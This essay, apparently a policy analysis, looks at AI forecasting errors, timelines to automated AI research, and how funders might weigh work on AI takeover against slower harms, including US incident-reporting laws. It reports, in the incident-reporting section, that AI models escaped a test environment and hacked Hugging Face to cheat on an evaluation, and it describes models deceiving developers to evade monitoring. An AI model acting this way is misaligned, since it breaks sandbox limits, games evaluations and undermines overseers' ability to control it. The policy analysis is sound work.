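*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures, but nearly everyone else predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and the advances they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

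Todd had joined LEAP and expected faster progress than most of its members. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On software tasks, LEAP's typical member expected AI to reach a time horizon of three to four hours, at an 80 per cent success rate, by the end of 2026. METR measured a time horizon of just over three hours while the panel was still answering the survey.

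Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a similar survey in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026.

LEAP members had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the top quartile of experts put the chance at 81 per cent and the bottom quartile at 30 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. An event that happens counts as 1, so the 81 per cent forecast scores 0.19², or about 0.04, and the 30 per cent forecast scores 0.7², or 0.49.

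These misses are less independent than they look. Todd thinks many of his own came from uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Anyone who expected it not to would have underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and revenue together.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that none has appeared. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion. People can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that society will change slowly, at least for a while.

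### Shorter timelines

The AI Futures Project's own dates have moved both ways. During 2025 they got later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. These are the main forecasts from 2026:

| Forecaster | Month | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
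| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | AGI, if it comes this century | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | AGI, if it comes this century | 2047 |
| Eli Lifland | August | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | August | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project team | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

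The milestones differ. The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Someone could accept the 2027 date and still expect AGI some years later, but a gap of more than twenty years would mean that automating AI research achieved surprisingly little.

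The November forecast rests mainly on one new estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

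Several rougher methods, such as extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Another reason for caution is that the team's August model, even with its most aggressive settings, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. In both gradings, the speed-up from AI was one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind *AI 2027*, yet three months later it was the measure that put reality ahead. Progress may have jumped, the earlier estimates may have been too low, or the new one may be too high. Either of the first two would justify an earlier date. Because most forecasters have recently underestimated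 the pace of progress, the new estimate deserves to be taken seriously despite its wide range.

### Does the right speed imply the right ending?

Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending to *AI 2027* in which humanity dies out, then wrote a happier one, starting from roughly the same premises, in which a small committee rules. The predictions graded so far all concern events before the story splits. Perfectly accurate predictions about revenue and coding would therefore support both endings equally.

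Speed can still change how likely the extremes are compared with the middle. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts by giving extinction 20 per cent, the committee 10 per cent and a muddle 70 per cent. AI then improves quickly, which this person thinks was four times as likely if the world is heading for either extreme as if it is heading for a muddle. Multiplying the first two figures by four gives 80, 40 and 70, and scaling these to add up to 100 gives 42, 21 and 37 per cent. Extinction is still twice as likely as the committee, but the probability of a muddle has fallen by almost half.

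Muddled outcomes lose less probability if some of them are compatible with rapid progress. Half of their 70 per cent might depend on AI reaching a plateau, as in *A Medium Scenario*, and half on institutions changing slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Rapid progress would then be as likely with slow institutions as on the way to an extreme outcome, and the same calculation would leave muddled outcomes with 59 per cent. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against a plateau but much weaker evidence against slow diffusion, because the economy has responded slowly.

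Skill at predicting the speed of AI progress also doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting harm. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the median AI expert. Since then, superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress by more than the experts have. They should raise their estimate if it was low because they expected weak AI, but if they thought people would keep control of strong AI, the last two years have provided little evidence for or against that view.

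The predictions that matter most for the scenario's ending can't be summarised as a pace. A company with a six-month lead could spend several months checking a dangerous system before its rivals caught up, but if its lead were only one month, it would have to persuade them to stop too. The closer race of 2026 therefore makes it harder for one company to pause on its own, though the absence of a concentrated Chinese effort may make an international agreement easier. Lifland and colleagues add that companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. If they are wrong about either, events could keep to the scenario's timetable and still end very differently.

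## How priorities would change

Baumann points out that some losses are easier to reduce than others. The best way for a funder to divide money and people between extreme and intermediate outcomes therefore depends on how much loss a little more work on each would prevent.

### What one more unit of work achieves

The invented example in the argument from stakes had expected losses of 50 points from an extreme outcome and 9 from a middling one. Suppose a skilled team could spend a year removing either 0.1 per cent of the extreme loss or 1 per cent of the middling loss. The first would save 0.05 points and the second 0.09, so the team should work on the middling outcome, even though the extreme one accounts for more than five times as much expected loss.

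This ranking depends on the team removing a much larger share of the middling loss than of the extreme one. The break-even ratio is 50 ÷ 9, or about 5.6 to 1, and the example assumes 10 to 1. Fairly modest changes can restore the original order:

| Change to the example | Saved by work on the extreme outcome | Saved by work on the middling outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A unit removes 0.4% of the middling loss, not 1% | 0.05 | 0.036 |
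| The extreme outcome has a 10% chance, not 5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| People later undo nine tenths of the middling damage | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| The middling loss is a permanent fifth of humanity's potential | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Work on the middling outcome saves 100 times as much in the bottom row as in the row above it. Investigating whether middling losses would last is therefore more useful than investigating whether the chance of a muddle is 45 or 50 per cent.

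Work on extreme outcomes might also do harm. A commenter on the essay by MacAskill and Assadi objects that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk from AI, because either slowing development or pressing on to beat reckless rivals might reduce it. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of removing 0.3 per cent of the expected loss and a 40 per cent chance of adding 0.2 per cent. On average it still removes 0.1 per cent, as in the example. Work on institutions can also backfire, so the risk of harm is a reason to examine projects closely, not to prefer work on intermediate outcomes.

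Extra work usually achieves less once people have taken the easy steps. Suppose each additional team on a problem saves 10 per cent less than the one before. The sixth team on the middling outcome saves 0.053 points. The seventh team would save 0.048 points there but 0.05 on the extreme outcome, so it should work on the extreme outcome. After that, new teams should alternate between the two. With 20 teams, the best division is 13 on the middling outcome and 7 on the extreme one, which saves 0.93 points. Putting all 20 on the middling outcome would save 0.79, and putting them all on the extreme one would save 0.44.

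### Work that counts twice

In the example so far, the muddle is the final outcome. If it is instead a stage before another outcome, work done during it can reduce the harm people suffer at the time and also affect that later outcome.

In the exit-rate model, with yearly chances of 3 per cent for a lasting bad ending and 5 per cent for a lasting good one, a muddle lasts 12.5 years on average. If it does 1.6 points of harm a year, the total is 20, the same as the middling loss in the original example. A project that cuts the yearly harm by 1 per cent prevents 0.2 points of loss. If the project also lowers the yearly chance of a bad ending from 3 to 2.99 per cent, the eventual chance of one falls from 37.5 to 37.42 per cent. With a loss of 1,000 points for a lasting bad state, that prevents almost 0.8 points more. The change in the chance of a bad ending is too small for anyone to detect, but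 it prevents about four times as much loss as the cut in yearly harm, which people would notice.

A rule requiring benefits offices to keep staff who can decide claims without AI might let claimants appeal to someone competent now and let the government take decisions back later. A faster AI system might shorten queues while officials forgot how to decide claims themselves. If that raised the yearly chance of a bad ending from 3 to just 3.003 per cent, the extra danger would outweigh the shorter queues.

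People who care only about extreme outcomes may therefore have good reason to work on muddled intermediate ones. But they would choose different projects from people who want to relieve present harm, because a project's visible results are a poor guide to its effect on the final outcome.

### Which work helps in which future

The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how much each kind of work would help.

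| Kind of work | Help against a sudden AI takeover | Help against a slow loss of human influence | Help in a lasting muddle | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Large | Some | Some | AI becomes more useful to an oligarch |
| Incident reporting | Some, if smaller failures come first | Small | Large | Officials overlook harms that the rules don't list |
| Resilient infrastructure and public knowledge | Small | Some | Large | People put up with a bad arrangement for longer |
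| Limits on concentrated power | Some | Large | Large | Regulators have more developers to supervise |
| Institutions that keep decisions reversible | Small | Large | Large | Later governments undo good decisions |
| Emergency plans for sudden catastrophe | Large, if people can act in time | Small | Some | Rulers abuse emergency powers |

None of the six helps a lot in every future. A funder who considered only takeover would choose alignment and emergency plans, and would do little about a slow loss of influence. One who considered only a muddle might neglect alignment, even though AI that reliably does what people intend would also make fewer mistakes in hospitals and banks.

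### Reporting incidents while they are small

Incident reporting has advanced furthest in law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

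- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

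A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition favours sudden disasters over harm that accumulates. Suppose AI agents acting on their own steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. The definition would also miss a government's gradual loss of the ability to work without AI, because there would be no incident to report.

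In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered California's AI safety law, and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold.

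The break-in was a partial harm and a warning of something much worse, so a reporting rule should cover events like it. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The company would benefit if smaller competitors struggled to pay for the extra monitoring, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's own new safeguards required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

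New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The definitions closely follow California's, so an escape that injured nobody would probably fall outside this law too. But the new state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which may let it cover such escapes without new legislation. Illinois also has a law that covers incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI.

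Incident reports are useful mainly when they change a later decision. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait. Suppose a safety rule would impose a loss of 4 points but prevent a loss of 10 if AI agents are prone to serious failures, which has a 30 per cent chance of being true. The expected benefit is 3 points, so a government that knew nothing more would reject the rule. If incident reports showed in time whether agents were prone to these failures, the government would adopt the rule only when needed, for an expected gain of 0.3 × (10 − 4), or 1.8 points. If the reports caught only half of the dangerous cases, the gain would be 0.9 points.

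The reports bring no gain if nobody acts on them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences California's reports will have. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions that legislators see may leave out what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due in January 2028. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that, in the meantime, states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials notice patterns that no single state could see.

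### Resilience and emergency plans

For infrastructure, resilience could mean power stations that engineers can run by hand, backups that an intruder can't reach, and more than one supplier for essential AI services. Suppose a country's hospitals all depend on one AI supplier, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. If the hospitals were divided among three independent suppliers, each with the same 2 per cent risk, the chance that at least one failed in a given year would rise to 5.9 per cent, but the chance that all three failed would be 0.02³, or less than one in 100,000. The country would accept more frequent small disruptions to make a total one much less likely.

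This protection disappears if the three suppliers all sell versions of the same underlying model, since one flaw could disable them together. A regulator would therefore need to know which model each service runs on, as well as how many suppliers there are.

Public knowledge needs similar protection. A country could keep official statistics that people can check without AI, pay for independent local reporting, and make sure some civil servants, doctors and engineers regularly practise working unaided. These measures would help voters recognise a slow loss of influence, but would do little to stop an AI already able to overpower the state.

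Emergency plans are for that more dangerous case. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified. These recommendations are not yet law, though the governor has already signed a law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models.

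OpenAI has already used a limited plan of this kind. It paused some work on a forthcoming model, Astra, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A pause works while the developer controls every copy. A shutdown order would be much less useful against copies that had escaped or that people had already downloaded, so officials would need to issue it early, when the evidence was still weak.

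### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose focusing on a wider class of "grand challenges" instead of only on preventing existential catastrophe. They define these as events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the whole future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place when AGI arrives.

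The threshold puts extreme and partial losses on one scale. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a decision that raised it to 80.08 per cent would increase expected value by 0.1 per cent, just meeting the threshold. Suppose a treaty on digital beings has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and a good treaty would make the future 2 per cent more valuable than a bad one. The expected difference is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 per cent, so the treaty also qualifies. If its chance of becoming permanent were only 1 per cent, the difference would be 0.02 per cent and the treaty would not qualify. Nobody can estimate permanence well enough to know which figure is right, so the threshold can help identify subjects to investigate but can't reliably determine which ones qualify.

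It also measures how much depends on an event, not what one more team could do about it. A small country's ministry might have no influence over a treaty between superpowers but considerable influence over whether its own officials stay competent.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying some permanent decisions and improving others. One way to delay is a reauthorisation clause, which makes a treaty lapse unless governments renew it. Suppose a treaty on space resources comes up for renewal every 20 years. If governments have a 10 per cent chance of dropping a good treaty each time, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals (0.9⁵). If they have a 30 per cent chance of dropping a bad one, it has a 17 per cent chance of surviving (0.7⁵). The clause helps if later governments can tell good treaties from bad ones, but in this example about two in five good treaties would also lapse.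 MacAskill and Assadi also recommend a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, which would leave the decision to people who know more.

To improve what becomes permanent, they recommend spreading power over AGI so that no single country or company predominates. Existing laws do little to spread it. The California Legislature set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support research outside the large companies, but only if lawmakers provide the money. New York will require large developers to identify anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of them. This doesn't limit the owners' power, but regulators would struggle to limit that power without this information.

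MacAskill and Assadi say that none of this makes work on existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. That is true, but a funder with a fixed budget chooses by relative value, so accepting their argument would still shift some money away from that work.

### A plan for one future or for several

A funder unsure which future is coming can compare plans by regret, meaning how far each plan falls short of the best available one in a given future. The table gives invented scores out of 100, with regret in brackets.

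| Plan | Sudden takeover | Slow decline | Lasting muddle | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only on preventing takeover | 90 (0) | 30 (50) | 40 (50) | 50 |
| Work only on institutions | 20 (70) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 70 |
| Do some of each | 65 (25) | 65 (15) | 70 (20) | 25 |

The mixed plan is never the best, but its largest regret is only 25, so a cautious funder would choose it. A funder with firm beliefs might choose another plan. If slow decline and a lasting muddle are equally likely, the plan that concentrates on takeover has the highest expected score when the chance of a takeover threat exceeds 57 per cent.

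The table also assumes that a point is worth the same in every future. If points in the takeover column were worth ten times as much, the mixed plan's regret there would be 250, while the takeover plan's largest regret would still be 50. The choice switches to the takeover plan once those points are worth more than twice as much as the others. Comparing regrets doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires a judgment about how much worse extreme outcomes are, which is disputed. Someone who thinks they are hundreds of times worse will concentrate on them whether they use regret or probabilities, unless work on institutions also makes takeover less likely.

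### Existing funders, divided effort and delay

Governments already pay for job training, cybersecurity and courts, so a charity that supported such work might only replace public money. If others would have done four fifths of it anyway, a unit that appeared to save 0.09 points would save only 0.018, well below the 0.05 from work on the extreme outcome. This is a strong reason to avoid subjects that already have large budgets.

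That argument is weaker against work on partial harms from much stronger AI, which may have no obvious funder even though present harms have many. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee enough people to carry it out. New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, little more than three months before the state's RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A funder could look for gaps like these and help fill them, for example by training people to investigate incidents.

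Dividing effort could also weaken work on catastrophe. An alignment programme with half the resources might achieve much less than half as much if it needs a minimum amount of computing power or a large enough team. If this lowered the mixed plan's score against takeover in the regret table from 65 to 30, the mixed plan's largest regret would be 60, and the plan that concentrates on takeover would be the safer choice.

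How serious this is depends on who would move. An alignment researcher who left to write a treaty might be hard to replace, but a constitutional lawyer who started working on AI would take nothing from alignment research. Timing is a bigger problem. If a reform takes five years and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AI takes over first, the reform has a 59 per cent chance of coming into use. Its value would fall from 0.09 to 0.053 points per unit, barely above the value of the work on extremes. If timelines are short, reporting rules and shutdown procedures that officials can introduce within months deserve priority over new international institutions.

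Resilience might only postpone a bad ending. If it slows every route out of a muddle equally, the eventual chance of a bad ending stays the same, as in the exit-rate model, but the extra years still have some value. Suppose resilience delays a loss of 1,000 points by ten years, and each of those years is worth 1 point to the people living in it. The delay alone is worth 10 points, and a 5 per cent chance that people use the time to prevent the loss is worth another 50.

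A programme may provide the 10 points and none of the 50 if it keeps essential services running while officials lose the skill and legal authority to take decisions back from AI. Funders could check for this by asking an office to work without its AI for a week.
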